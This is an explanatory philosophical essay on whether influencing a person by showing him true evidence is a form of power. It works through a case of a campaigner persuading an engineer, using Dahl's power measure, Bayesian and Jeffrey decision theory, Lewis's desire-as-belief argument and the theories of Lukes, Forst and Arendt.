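# Indirect power over a person through evidence that changes his beliefs and desires

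## What is indirect power through evidence?

One person can change what another does by showing him evidence that changes what he believes and, in turn, what he wants. Writers on power have often listed this kind of influence with force, threats and bribes. The grouping is odd, because doctors, teachers and honest friends also show people evidence.

An engineer's contract, for example, requires him to keep his firm's test data secret. He has done so for years and has no wish to stop. A campaigner for product safety then shows him several studies suggesting that publishing such data would prevent injuries. He checks the studies against what he knows of the tests and finds them sound. He comes to want to publish the data, and a month later he does. The campaigner wanted him to publish from the start, but she has not threatened him, paid him or told him anything false.

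The case adapts one from *Automatic Authorities* (2024), an essay on power and AI by the philosopher Seth Lazar. In his version, Alice works for a competitor of Bob's firm and wants his corporate secrets. She can threaten to have his arm broken if he keeps quiet, hack his computer so that it uploads his emails to a server where she can read them, or share evidence that revealing the secrets would benefit society at large, and so change both his beliefs and his desires. Lazar counts all three as power over Bob, though he says that Alice exercises it "more indirectly" in the last. Alice has a commercial motive, whereas the campaigner wants the outcome her evidence supports. This removes one reason to suspect the campaigner and lets us consider the question about power separately.

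### What changes in the engineer, and what does not

Before the meeting, the engineer believed that publication would probably help nobody. Philosophers call degrees of belief credences and express them as probabilities between 0 and 1. Suppose his credence that publication would prevent injuries rose from 0.1 to 0.7 when he read the studies. Evidence is anything that makes a claim more or less probable for someone who learns it, so the studies are evidence for him even though they don't prove the claim.

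The campaigner has also changed some of his desires. He always wanted people not to get hurt, and he wanted this for its own sake. That is a final desire, and she did not change it. His desire to publish the data is new, and it is instrumental because he wants publication for what he believes it will bring about. If he learned that the data would help nobody, he would no longer want to publish it.

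His options have not changed. Both the day before the meeting and the day after, he could stay silent and keep his job, or publish and risk dismissal and a lawsuit. He now thinks differently about the consequences of one option, though those consequences are the same as before.

### Other ways to the same publication

The crudest way for the campaigner to get the data out would have been force. She could have broken into the engineer's computer and posted the files, or pressed his hand down on the key. Either way, the data would have come out without the engineer doing anything. On this basis, Kiener's *Coercion*, an entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes physical coercion, which determines how a body moves, from what he calls volitional coercion, which needs the victim to act.

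Coercion is the use of force or threats to control what a person does. The volitional type usually works through a threat. If the campaigner threatens to have the engineer's arm broken unless he publishes, he still has to do the publishing himself, and he does it to avoid the harm. He has lost the option he had the day before of staying silent and unharmed.

A threat changes a person's options, but like evidence it also works through his beliefs. It will not move the engineer if he never hears it or takes it for a joke. Threats and evidence differ in who made the belief true. The engineer would lose an arm for staying silent only because the campaigner has arranged it to move him, whereas it was already true before she met him that publishing would prevent injuries. The same words can be evidence or a threat. "You will be disgraced if this comes out later" is a warning, and so evidence, from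 somebody with no hand in the matter, but a threat from somebody who will make sure it comes out unless the engineer publishes first.

Payment changes the engineer's options by adding one, which is to publish and collect the money. Many theorists hold that only threats coerce, because a threat proposes to make a person worse off than some baseline, while an offer proposes to make him better off. The baseline can be hard to fix. Kiener retells an example from Robert Nozick, whose 1969 article still shapes the debate. A slave owner who beats his slave every morning says that he will skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer if the baseline is what normally happens, but a threat if the baseline is what morality requires. The dispute matters little for sorting the campaigner's methods, because a payment works by attaching money to one of the engineer's options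 whether or not it coerces him.

Orders are harder to classify. The campaigner has no authority over the engineer, but suppose she headed his division and told him to publish. If he obeys for fear of being fired, her order works as a threat. But people also obey because they accept that somebody has the right to decide, which need not involve pay or punishment. *Giving Practical Reasons* (2011), by the philosopher David Enoch, distinguishes three ways to give someone a reason. One person can point out a reason that the other already had. She can also change the circumstances so that a reason he already had now bears on what he does, which Enoch calls triggering. Or she can make a request, which seems to create a new reason. For example, you had no reason to read my draft, but now that I have asked, you do. According to a review of Enoch's work on Jotwell, a website on legal scholarship, many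 people think commands create reasons in the same way. If that is right, an order changes the engineer's situation, because staying silent, which used to be loyal, is now disobedient. Showing him the studies is the first kind of reason-giving, while the order is closer to threats and payments.

Some other methods, like evidence, leave his options unchanged. The campaigner could forge the studies, which would be deception, or intentionally causing a false belief. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a paper on how AI agents steer one another, ties deception to false inputs, but a person can also deceive with true ones. For example, she might show him real injury figures from before the firm corrected a fault and let him assume they are current.

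The campaigner could also work on the engineer's feelings. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), Robert Noggle imagines that Irving has run out of reasons to give Tonya but still wants her to change her plans. Irving can make her feel guilty, nag her, heighten one of her fears, or lead her to doubt her own judgement so that she relies on his. The campaigner could do any of these to the engineer, for instance by telephoning him every evening about another photograph of an injured child until he gives in. Such tactics are usually called manipulation, which is influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion and that most people think misuses the target's mind. Philosophers have not agreed on an exact definition. Some of Irving's tactics also resemble threats. When he makes it clear that he will sulk or withdraw his friendship, he makes one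 of Tonya's options worse for her.

The campaigner used rational persuasion, which is influence by reasons and evidence that the other person can weigh for himself. The engineer had the studies, the time to read them, and the training to find fault with them.

### Direct and indirect power

In this report, indirect power over a person works by changing what he believes and wants while his options stay the same. Direct power works on his body or his options, as force, threats and payments do, and orders are counted as direct power too. The influencer is the person who exercises indirect power, and the target is the person whose mind and conduct it changes.

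Calling power direct or indirect neither praises nor condemns it. An employer who pays fair wages still has direct power over her staff. The forged study, the nightly photographs and the honest study are all examples of indirect power, so classifying them this way doesn't show which of them wrongs the engineer.

Other writers draw the line between direct and indirect power elsewhere. In *Power*, Russell (1938) divided influence over individuals into direct physical power over the body, rewards and punishments, and influence on opinion, which he called "propaganda in its broadest sense". He described only the first as direct. (He put military drill in the third group, though he admitted that it produces habits without any intervening opinion.) *Inter-Agent Influence* treats all influence as indirect, including coercion by threats, because even a threat works through the target's own decision.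 This makes sense if the main contrast is with physical force, but it groups the threat of a broken arm with the honest study, and the difference between those two matters most in the engineer's case.

Manipulation can also be either direct or indirect. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, discusses a case from the philosopher Joel Rudinow. A man called Smith asks a psychiatric clinic to admit him, and the admitting officer refuses. Smith tells her what he is going to do, then climbs a water tower and makes a scene. The police talk him down, bring him back and suggest a night's observation, and the clinic takes him in. Smith has manipulated the police by making them falsely believe he is a suicide risk. The officer need not believe anything false, because she knew his plan, but he has left her no workable alternative to admitting him. In the terms used here, his power over the police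 was indirect and his power over the officer direct, and it seems natural to call both manipulation.

### Power over and power to

All this assumes that the campaigner has power over the engineer. People commonly speak of power either as an ability to do something or as a relation in which one person has power over another. The engineer has the power to publish the data because he has the files and the password. The standard statement of power over somebody comes from the political scientist Robert Dahl, who proposed in *The Concept of Power* (1957) that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something "that B would not otherwise do". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) reports that some theorists treat power over others as itself an ability, that of imposing one's will on them. The campaigner cannot publish the data herself,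 but she may be able to get the engineer to publish it.

Dahl's formula rests on a comparison with what would have happened anyway. A man who stands on a street corner and commands the passing drivers to keep to the right has no power over them, even though every one of them keeps to the right. A policeman who turns the traffic off its usual course does have it. Dahl made the comparison into a measure. For the engineer it would run:

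M = P(he publishes, given that she shows him the studies) − P(he publishes, given that she does not)

Dahl's example was a student, Jones, who has a 1 per cent chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If Dahl politely asks him to read it, the chance stays at 1 per cent, so M is 0 and asking gives Dahl no power. If Dahl threatens to fail him, the chance rises to 99 per cent and M is 0.98. Suppose the engineer had a 2 per cent chance of publishing if nobody approached him and a 60 per cent chance once he had seen the studies. Then M is 0.58, which is a good deal of power, although over a single decision.

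Dahl's formula takes no account of how A gets B to act. Dahl used "power", "influence" and "control" interchangeably, and Noggle observes that the definition is broad enough to include physical force, coercion, manipulation and rational persuasion. If the campaigner had raised the engineer's chance of publishing to 60 per cent by threatening to injure his arm, M would still have been 0.58. If she had both threatened him and shown him the studies, he might have taken the threat for a bluff and published because of what he read. According to Kiener, most theorists would deny that she coerced him in that case, since he did not act to avoid the harm, but M measures only the increase in his chance of publishing. The campaigner therefore has power over the engineer on Dahl's formula, though she would not on some rival theories, which add further conditions such as a conflict of interests between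 the two parties.

That need not mean she has taken anything from him. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, borrows Amy Allen's example of an honourable basketball coach who decides how the players train and which positions they play, with their consent and for the good of their careers. The coach has power over the team, but it would be strange to say that he disempowers them. Likewise, the engineer left the meeting knowing more about the consequences of his own actions.

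### The puzzle

The engineer would have kept the secret if the campaigner had stayed at home, which is why it seems right to say that she got him to do what she wanted. But he would also have kept it if the studies had been shoddy, because he would have handed them back, so it seems right to say that he made up his own mind. When she threatens him, his disclosure still depends on her but not on the studies, because a broken arm hurts just as much whatever they show. When she forges the studies, his disclosure depends to some extent on their quality, since he would have thrown out a clumsy forgery, but he is judging material that she invented.

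When the studies are honest, both hold in full, and it is not obvious how they fit together. Lazar argues that there is a presumptive objection to exercising power over people, even for a good end, because it affects their freedom and their standing as equals. If that applies to the campaigner, she needs some justification for showing a man a true study. That sounds absurd, but less so given that she chose the man, the studies and the moment, and that he then did what she had wanted all along.

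## How does evidence change what a person believes and wants?

The studies influenced the engineer only through what he already believed and wanted. Decision theory, which models how a rational person's beliefs and desires combine into choices, can show how much each contributed.

Suppose that by publishing, the engineer would lose 6 units of value through lost pay, legal trouble and the discomfort of breaking a promise, whether or not the data do any good. If publication benefits society, he values the benefit at 16, so publishing is worth +10 to him overall. If it doesn't, publishing is worth −6. Silence is worth 0. Only the proportions between the numbers matter.

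Suppose also that his credence in the benefit is 0.2 before he meets the campaigner. To find what publishing is worth to him, we multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add the results:

Value of publishing = 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−6) = −2.8

Silence is better, so he keeps quiet. If c is his credence that publishing has a benefit, the value of publishing is 10c − 6(1 − c), or 16c − 6. This is zero when c is 0.375, and above that he prefers to publish. He therefore wants to publish when c is between 0.375 and 0.5, even though he still thinks there is probably no benefit.

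### How the studies change his credence

Bayes' rule states how a rational person's credence responds to evidence. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false. A credence of 0.2 corresponds to odds of 0.2 to 0.8, or 1 to 4. In terms of odds, the rule is:

New odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if the claim is false)

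The part in brackets, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio, measures how strong the evidence is. Suppose the studies had an 80 per cent chance of coming out as they did if publication would prevent injuries, and a 20 per cent chance if it would not. The ratio is then 4. Multiplying the engineer's odds of 1:4 by 4 gives 4:4, which is even, so his credence is now 0.5. The expected value of publishing is now 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−6) = +2, so he wants to do it.

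Any evidence with a likelihood ratio above 2.4 would have changed his mind. The tipping point of 0.375 corresponds to odds of 3 to 5, which is 2.4 times his old odds. The likelihood ratio of 4 assumes that the campaigner did not select these studies from a larger set because they favoured her. A later study that was four times as likely if there was no benefit would bring his credence back down to 0.2, and he would want to stay silent again.

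The same studies would affect his colleagues differently. One who started with a credence of 0.05 would end at about 0.17, and publishing would still be worth about −3.2 to her. Another might start at 0.2 like the engineer but have a family to support, and rate the downside of publishing at 12. He would also end at 0.5, but he would stay silent, because 16 × 0.5 − 12 is −4. For a colleague who didn't care whether strangers got hurt, publishing would be worth −6 at any credence, so no study of injuries could change his decision. On Dahl's measure, the campaigner has power over the engineer but none over these three colleagues.

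The engineer may also be unsure what his evidence is, perhaps because he read the studies quickly or wonders whether they are genuine. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey generalised Bayes' rule for such cases. His formula, given in *Desire Beyond Belief* (Hájek and Pettit 2004), averages the credences the person would have under each version of the evidence, weighted by how likely he now thinks each version is. The engineer's credence would be 0.5 if the studies found what they appear to have found, and about 0.06 if they found no effect. If he is 80 per cent sure that they found what they appear to have found, his new credence is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.06, or about 0.41, and he publishes. If he is only 70 per cent sure, it is about 0.37, which is slightly too low for him to publish.

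### What happens to his desires

| | Before the meeting | After the meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing, with a benefit | +10 | +10 |
| Publishing, without a benefit | −6 | −6 |
| Silence | 0 | 0 |
| Credence in the benefit | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Publishing | −2.8 | +2 |

The value of publishing has changed only because it depends on his credence, as we would expect of an instrumental desire.

In *The Logic of Decision*, Jeffrey extended this kind of sum from actions to anything that can be true or false. The desirability of a proposition A is:

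Des(A) = P(S₁ | A) × Des(A and S₁) + P(S₂ | A) × Des(A and S₂) + …

Here S₁, S₂ and so on are possibilities of which exactly one is true, and P(S₁ | A) is the probability of S₁ given A. The desirability of A is the average desirability of the ways A could be true, weighted by how likely each is if A is true. If A is "the engineer publishes" and the possibilities are "there is a benefit" and "there is no benefit", the formula gives A a desirability of −2.8 before the meeting and +2 after it.

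Bradley and Stefánsson explain in *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) that desirability in this sense usually means news value, or how much a person would welcome learning that A is true. The act that would be the best news is not always the best choice. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* describes a person who believes that smoking is harmless but that a single gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. Learning that he is going to smoke would be bad news for him, but giving up would do nothing to prevent cancer. The engineer doesn't have this problem, because publishing would cause the benefit and not merely be a sign of it.

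Evidence changes desirabilities because the weights in the average are probabilities. But a complete description of how things might go leaves nothing to average. In one such description, the engineer publishes, forty people avoid injury, he loses his job in March, and so on through every detail he could care about. No study could make this outcome more or less attractive to him, since the description already includes anything he could learn from one. Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, note that on the standard picture a person's desire for such a maximally specific proposition does not depend on his beliefs at all. We can therefore use these propositions, as Schwarz does in *A note on the scaling of desirability*, to separate what a person values from what he believes. *Supposition and Choice* follows Jeffrey in calling a change "doxastic" if it comes from a change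 of belief, as the engineer's did, and "valuational" if the underlying values have changed.

Jeffrey, however, set the zero of his scale at the value of a proposition that is certain to be true, because hearing it is no news. Once the engineer is certain that he will publish, "I publish" is no longer news to him, so its desirability falls to 0 and that of silence to −2. Publishing with a benefit falls from +10 to +8, and publishing without one from −6 to −8. Every number drops by 2, but his preferences depend on the gaps between the numbers, which stay the same. Evidence leaves the values of complete outcomes fixed in this sense.

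### Could evidence reach his final desires?

The campaigner relied on the engineer's wish that people not get hurt. She would have had much more power if her evidence could have created that wish in someone who lacked it, such as the colleague with no interest in strangers.

David Hume held that reason alone could not do this, writing in the *Treatise of Human Nature* that reason "is, and ought only to be, the slave of the passions". In *Desire as belief II* (1996, reprinted 1999), the philosopher David Lewis takes "passions" to cover all desires, including calm ones, and "reason" to mean the faculty that regulates belief. On this view, beliefs guide a person towards what he wants but do not settle what he wants for its own sake. Hume thought it was not contrary to reason to prefer "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger" (quoted in Dietrich and List's *Where do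 preferences come from?*, 2012). For him, a desire is unreasonable only when it rests on a false belief, and strictly speaking the fault is then in the belief, so the indifferent colleague is not making a mistake that a study could correct.

People seem to act on beliefs about what is good even when those beliefs conflict with their desires. Lewis describes such a case in *Desire as belief* (1988, reprinted 1999). A philosophy department has to choose between two candidates, Neiss and Meane. Neiss is your friend, affable and fair-minded. Meane is the opposite, but slightly better at philosophy. You reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe that this would be the better outcome. An opponent of Hume would say that your belief moved you against your desire. Lewis replies that you also had a desire to hire the best candidate, but a "cold" one, which gave you no pleasure or enthusiasm. He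 could say the same of an engineer who dreads publishing and does it anyway. The reply is rather too easy, since a Humean can find a cold desire behind any action. Lewis also had a more formal argument.

### Lewis's argument against desire as belief

Lewis's target was the thesis that a rational person desires something exactly as much as he believes it to be good. If it were true, evidence that preventing injuries is good would also be evidence that gave a rational person a desire to prevent them. We measure desires on a scale from 0 to 1, write V(A) for how much a person values A, and write P for his credences. The thesis is then:

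V(A) = P(A is good)

Lewis adds a second principle, which later writers call Invariance. It says that learning that A is true does not change how much a person values A. If both hold, and the thesis continues to hold after he learns A, then his credence that A is good must be the same before and after he learns that A is true:

P(A is good | A) = P(A is good)

So the truth of A and the goodness of A must be independent. Lewis then shows that ordinary learning destroys this independence, even in a person who starts with it.

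Suppose the engineer doesn't know whether somebody else has already leaked the data. He has a credence of 1/2 that they are out and 1/2 that it would be good if they were, and he treats the two questions as independent. Each of the four possibilities therefore has a credence of 1/4. A colleague he trusts completely then tells him, "Either they're out already, or it would be good if they were." This rules out the possibility that the data are not out and it would not be good if they were. The remaining three now have a credence of 1/3 each. In two of them it is good for the data to be out, so his credence in that is 2/3, and by the thesis, he values publication at 2/3. Next he learns that the data are out. Two equally likely possibilities are left, and publication is good in one of them. By the thesis, he now values it at 1/2, but by Invariance, he still values it at 2/3.

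The thesis and Bayesian updating can't both be kept, and Lewis thought it more reasonable to give up the thesis. His 1988 version reached the same conclusion with Jeffrey's more general updating rule and harder algebra. Hájek and Pettit point out that weakening the thesis so that desire only roughly matches belief doesn't help, because the two can differ greatly.

### Replies to Lewis

Bradley and Stefánsson reject Invariance. In Jeffrey's theory, which Lewis was using, the desirability of a proposition moves towards that of no news as a person becomes certain of it. An engineer who already knows that the data are out cannot still welcome this as news. This undercuts Lewis's argument, but Bradley and Stefánsson also reject every version of the thesis that recognises only two levels of goodness. They defend a proposal by John Broome, who argues in *Desire, belief and expectation* (1991) that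 a rational person desires something in proportion to its expected goodness. If the engineer is half sure that publication has a goodness of 10 and half sure that it has a goodness of −6, he should desire it to degree 2. Broome thinks that Humeans and their opponents should both accept this. Bradley and Stefánsson show that it is consistent with Bayesian decision theory, provided that the content of claims about value can vary.

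Hájek and Pettit also let that content vary. The word "here" refers to different places depending on where it is said. If "good" similarly depends on the state of mind of the person judging, "it is good that the data are out" may express a different claim once the engineer's credences have changed. Lewis's argument works only if the claim stays the same throughout. He anticipated this reply and thought it too easy, because for almost any desire one can find some proposition with a matching credence, and nothing makes it the proposition that A is objectively good. Hájek and Pettit answer that several established theories of ethics make goodness or rightness depend partly on the agent's state of mind. That seems a fair answer to Lewis's objection, but it would disappoint anyone who hoped that evidence could reveal to the engineer a good that didn't depend on what he thought.

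Bradley and List give another reply, which applies more directly to the campaigner. They separate factual claims, such as how many injuries publication would prevent, from evaluative ones, such as how much an injury matters. They show that the thesis and Invariance can both hold if a person treats the two kinds of claim as independent and we apply the thesis only to factual outcomes. If he does not treat them as independent, Invariance is no longer plausible, because learning that something is true may rightly give him evidence about whether it is good. They write that Lewis's argument is therefore "valid only in cases in which it is unsound".

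On their construction, however, purely factual evidence never changes a purely evaluative belief. So even if the engineer's final desires followed his beliefs about the good, the injury studies would not change those desires. The campaigner would need other evidence, such as a moral argument or the testimony of somebody whose judgement the engineer trusted. But if the engineer treats factual and evaluative claims as connected, the studies might change his final desires.

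Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, argues that Lewis divides up the possibilities wrongly. Let H be the claim that a good state of affairs obtains. H is trivially good and its denial is trivially not good, so the desire-as-belief thesis gives them values of 1 and 0. Using these values in Jeffrey's averaging formula, Campbell derives that a person's credence that A is good equals his credence in H given A. "Publication is good" then already means something like "things are good, given publication". Learning that publication has happened cannot change a credence that already assumes it, so the independence Lewis attacked still holds. Lewis could answer with his earlier work, which was meant to prove that no single proposition can always match a conditional credence in this way. Campbell replies that this would be a new argument and that the earlier results are disputed.

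Lewis's argument is thus less damaging than it first looked, and it is about ideal reasoners. Byrne and Hájek, in *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory* (1997), strengthened his result but allowed that an opponent might say it applies only to "hyper-idealised rational agents". Bradley and Stefánsson add that a Humean can accept the thesis as a requirement of rationality, since ordinary people often fail to want what they think good. Decision theory therefore doesn't settle whether an actual engineer could pick up a new final desire from what he reads, but it seems quite possible. He might publish for the sake of safety, spend years defending what he did, and come to value openness for itself. The studies would have started this change, though none of them was evidence that openness is worth wanting for its own sake.

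### When different properties come to matter

The philosopher-economists Franz Dietrich and Christian List think standard decision theory is too rigid because it treats preferences over complete outcomes as fixed, so any change of mind has to come from information. *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change* (2011) gives the example of a businessman who survives a plane crash and devotes his life to charity. It is hard to believe that he changed only because he learned something from the crash.

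In Dietrich and List's model, an option has many properties, but only some of them motivate a person at a given time. They call these properties "motivationally salient". For example, drivers who once preferred big cars for their convenience switched to small ones when climate change became a political issue. They already knew that big cars burn more fuel, and big cars were still just as convenient, but fuel use now motivated them.

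Dietrich and List illustrate the 2012 version of the model with a choice between two cakes, one sweet but unhealthy and the other healthy but not sweet. A person prefers the sweet cake when only sweetness is salient, and the healthy one when health is salient too. Her preference reverses, but she ranks combinations of properties in the same order throughout: sweet and healthy together, then healthy alone, then sweet alone, then neither. Dietrich and List call this stable ranking her weighing relation. Her preferences change because different properties enter into it.

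In the 2011 model, options have positions on several dimensions, and an option's value is the sum of its values on the salient dimensions. Dietrich and List prove that if at least three dimensions matter, preferences that meet two conditions take this form. First, a person must be indifferent between options that are the same on every salient dimension. Second, roughly, a newly salient dimension can change his preference between two options only if they differ on it.

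For example, publishing is worth 16c − 6 to the engineer, where c is his credence, 16c comes from the injuries publishing might prevent, and −6 comes from what he would lose by it. If he never thinks about injuries when he thinks about his work, publishing is worth −6 to him whatever his credence. If something makes him consider injuries too while his credence is 0.2, publishing is worth −2.8, and he still stays silent. But if he thinks only about injuries and forgets what he would lose, publishing is worth 16 × 0.2, or +3.2, and he wants to do it although he has learned nothing.

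The engineer's final desires have changed if they are his preferences over complete outcomes, but not if they are his weighing relation. Dietrich and List offer a second interpretation of their model, on which a person has stable preferences over the options as he perceives them and only his perception changes. They leave the choice between the two interpretations to psychology. Hume could accept either, since in neither case has evidence shown the engineer that he ought to want something new.

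Dietrich and List accept that some changes in preference can be explained as learning, but give several reasons why not all can. An economist might explain the engineer's change this way, by describing his options more finely. But a person who learns by Bayes' rule must already have given some probability to whatever he learns, so he cannot have been unaware of it. Information also tends to rule possibilities out for good, whereas salience comes and goes. A man fighting an alcohol addiction may stay out of a bar because he expects that seeing the drinks will make him want one, even though he already knows they are there. To explain every such change as learning, we would have to assume that people have beliefs about an enormous number of finely divided outcomes, which is not very plausible as psychology.

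### Side effects of seeing the evidence

The campaigner cannot show the engineer evidence without also drawing his attention to it. Suppose she gives him a photograph of an injured child. He already knew that such injuries happen, and the photograph is just as likely to exist whether or not publication would prevent them, so its likelihood ratio is 1. If it affected him only as evidence, his credence would stay at 0.2 and he would still prefer silence. If he now wants to publish, the photograph has affected him in some other way. It may have made injuries more vivid, or drawn his attention away from what he could lose by publishing.

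Even a sober report can make an issue more salient to its reader. An engineer who spends an evening reading tables of injury figures will be thinking about injuries, whatever the figures are. Dietrich and List mention the political scientist William Riker, who argued that a clever politician can win votes by changing which issues are salient, without changing what anybody believes about them. A campaigner may change what is salient without intending to.

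In principle, we can test whether a person has only learned from evidence by comparing how far his belief moved with how far he would have said beforehand that it should. Jeffrey, in *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, held that simple updating by Bayes' rule is right only if a person becomes certain of the evidence and its bearing on other questions stays the same for him. Before the meeting, the engineer would have said that studies like these should take him from 0.2 to 0.5. If he reads them and goes to 0.8, something besides the studies has moved him, perhaps the campaigner's confidence or the length of the evening. But few people could say in advance how far a given piece of evidence should move them, so the test is hard to apply.

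An observer who sees him publish also cannot tell whether he came to think the benefit likelier or came to care about it more. Suppose vividness multiplies the weight he gives to injuries by w, so that publishing is worth 16wc − 6. With his credence c still at 0.2, he will want to publish once w is above 1.875. With w at 1, he will want to publish once c is above 0.375, which is 1.875 times his old credence. Either change can lead him to publish because his choice depends only on the product of w and c.

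To separate the two, the observer would have to ask him other questions. The observer could ask at what odds he would bet on a fall in injuries after publication, which depends on his credence, and how much pay he would give up to prevent one injury for certain, which depends on the weight he gives to injuries. Even these answers do not fully separate the two. Because a vivid case comes easily to mind, he may overestimate how common such injuries are, so vividness may raise his credence too. Or he may have learned from the photograph how bad the injuries are, which he had known only as a number.

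The engineer may also have looked at the photograph and concluded that he had been giving injuries too little weight. Bradley, in *The kinematics of belief and desire* (2007), treats preference change as a matter of judgement and of making up one's mind, not as the mechanical result of fixed desires and new information. On that account, the engineer's change could be reasonable even though the photograph was not evidence for anything he doubted. How long the change lasts might offer a clue to its cause. If his resolve has gone a week later, while he still puts the benefit at 0.5, it probably came more from what he was attending to that evening than from the studies.

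## Is persuading someone with evidence power over him?

Political theorists disagree about whether persuasion is a form of power. In *Persuasion as a Political Concept*, Burnell and Reeve (1984) report that Felix Oppenheim says it is, William Connolly says it is not, and Steven Lukes answers "Yes and No". Lukes (2005) explained his answer in *Power: A Radical View*, first published in 1974. He wrote that rational persuasion is power in that one person gets another to do or think what he otherwise would not. But the other person accepts the reasons for himself, so the reasons, or his acceptance of them, seem responsible for the change, rather than the persuader. Lukes saw no way to resolve this and attributed it to a conflict between causality and autonomy.

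His two answers match what seemed true of the engineer: the campaigner got him to publish, and he made up his own mind.

### Reasons to call it power

Persuading someone with evidence counts as power over him in the philosopher Rainer Forst's theory. In *Noumenal Power*, Forst (2015) defines power as the capacity to motivate another person to think or do something he would not otherwise have thought or done. This is close to Dahl's formula, but Forst adds that power always works by changing the reasons a person recognises. He calls it "noumenal", after the Greek word for mind. His examples include a powerful speech, a well-founded recommendation, a seduction, an order and a threat.

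Threats belong on that list because they too have to give the victim a reason to act. A kidnapper has power over a family as long as they believe him and therefore see a reason to pay. If they stop taking him seriously, he can still kill the hostage, but he can no longer get them to pay. Forst makes a similar point about revolutions, where a tank can still crush a crowd that has stopped fearing it but no longer has power over them.

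Physical force is not power in Forst's sense, because a man the police handcuff and carry away doesn't do anything. The threat to break the engineer's arm and the honest study would both count as power.

Forst calls an effect power only if the influencer intended it. Otherwise, he calls it influence. He does not require the reasons to be good, so calling something power neither praises nor condemns it. In *Noumenal power revisited*, a reply to his critics, Forst (2018) writes that a good teacher whose word he trusts exercises power over him if she wants him to accept what she says. The campaigner has power over the engineer in the same sense.

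Social psychologists also count information as a source of power. In 1959 John French and Bertram Raven listed five bases of social power: rewards, coercion, legitimate authority, expertise, and the target's wish to be like the influencer. Raven later added information as a sixth. The campaigner's power over the engineer rested on information, because he read the studies and saw for himself what they showed. If he had published because he trusted her word as an expert, her power would have rested on expertise.

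Lukes had another reason to take influence over beliefs and desires seriously. Dahl had studied power in New Haven by looking at who got their way in disputes over redevelopment, schools and political nominations. Lukes objected that someone who can shape what people want may never need to win a dispute, because none will arise. People may accept their place because they cannot imagine another, or because they think God ordained it. In a passage quoted in Social Theory Applied's *Social theory and the problem of power pt 4 the 3rd dimension* (2013), Lukes suggested that shaping other people's desires to suit your own purposes is "the supreme exercise of power". Someone who first met the campaigner and the engineer after their meeting would see that they agreed, and might wrongly conclude that neither had influenced the other.

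This doesn't settle the engineer's case, because Lukes originally said that one person has power over another only when she affects him in a way that goes against his interests. Publishing could get the engineer fired, which is against his interests in a narrow sense. But Lukes thought it was up to each person to identify his real interests, choosing under conditions of relative autonomy and independently of the other person's power. The engineer might well have published if he had found the studies himself in a library. If so, the campaigner did not act against his interests, and on Lukes's scheme she had influence over him but no power.

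Lukes has since dropped the condition about interests. In a new preface to the book, which Circus Bazaar (2025) published, he describes power over others as the capacity to secure their compliance, whether or not this is to their advantage. Even so, according to Forst, Lukes denies that the trusted teacher exercises power. Forst thinks this is because Lukes still takes domination as his model. The word "compliance" may also partly explain it. A pupil who follows a proof and accepts its conclusion agrees with his teacher, but it would be odd to say that he complies with her.

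### Reasons to deny it

In a passage of *On Violence* that Lukes quotes, Hannah Arendt defines power differently, as the human ability "to act in concert". Power belongs to a group and disappears when the group breaks up, so no individual has it. By this definition, the campaigner has no power over the engineer, but neither does a gunman, who has only the means of violence. Arendt also held that persuasion presupposes equality, whereas authority needs neither force nor argument. If the head of the engineer's division has authority over him, she can tell him to publish. Once she starts arguing, she has put her authority aside and is treating him as an equal.

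Lukes complains that Arendt's definition of power hides what most people study under that name, which is how some people get others to comply. That is a fair objection to her choice of word, but we can accept it and still think that arguing with somebody is importantly different from commanding him.

Jürgen Habermas bases a similar distinction on what the speaker is trying to do. In communicative action, people try to reach an understanding that each can accept for good reasons. In strategic action, they try to produce an effect on one another, and money or power can take the place of discussion. The campaigner is hard to classify. She went to the meeting to get the data published, which sounds strategic. But if she would have changed her own mind had the engineer found a fatal flaw in the studies, she was also trying to reach an understanding with him.

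Burnell and Reeve think a persuader may be set on a particular result, as when someone wants a friend to give up smoking. But she must think her reasons are good, be willing in principle to share her doubts, and accept that her own position could change. They also rule out threats and offers, but a threat can be hard to tell from a warning. Suppose a minister warns workers in a nationalised industry that a strike for higher pay will lead to redundancies. He may say he is only pointing out the effect of a bigger wage bill. The workers may reply that the redundancies will follow only if his government refuses to raise the industry's subsidy, and that his warning is therefore a threat.

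The philosopher Stanley Benn argued in *Freedom and Persuasion* (1967) that rational persuasion leaves a person free. Unlike a threat, the studies left the engineer with all his options. This is a strong reason to think that the campaigner did not wrong him, but a weaker one to think that she had no power over him, unless power over a person always reduces his freedom. The basketball coach who directs willing players seems to have power over them without reducing their freedom.

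Raven noted that when information changes a person's mind, the change no longer depends on the influencer, unlike changes produced by the other bases of power. A worker who wears a safety harness only for fear of a fine may take it off when the inspector leaves. If he understands what a fall would do to him, he will keep it on even if he forgets who explained the danger.

The engineer waited a month before he published. Suppose the campaigner changed her mind during that month and wanted him to stay silent. If she had threatened him, she could have withdrawn the threat, and he would have gone back to keeping the secret. If he had been relying on her expertise, she could have told him that she had made a mistake. But he had read the studies himself, so she would have needed new evidence or some other method to stop him. She had largely used up whatever power she had over his decision by the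 end of the meeting.

### Does all power work through reasons?

Forst's critics have mostly attacked his claim that power always works through reasons. In *Is Power Noumenal in Nature?*, Besch (2020) argues that the claim is either trivial or false. It is trivial if it means only that power affects what people see reason to do, because other things do that too. A strawberry can give someone a reason to eat another, and a rock face can give a climber a reason to climb it. The claim is false if it means that powerful people always offer reasons in discussion.

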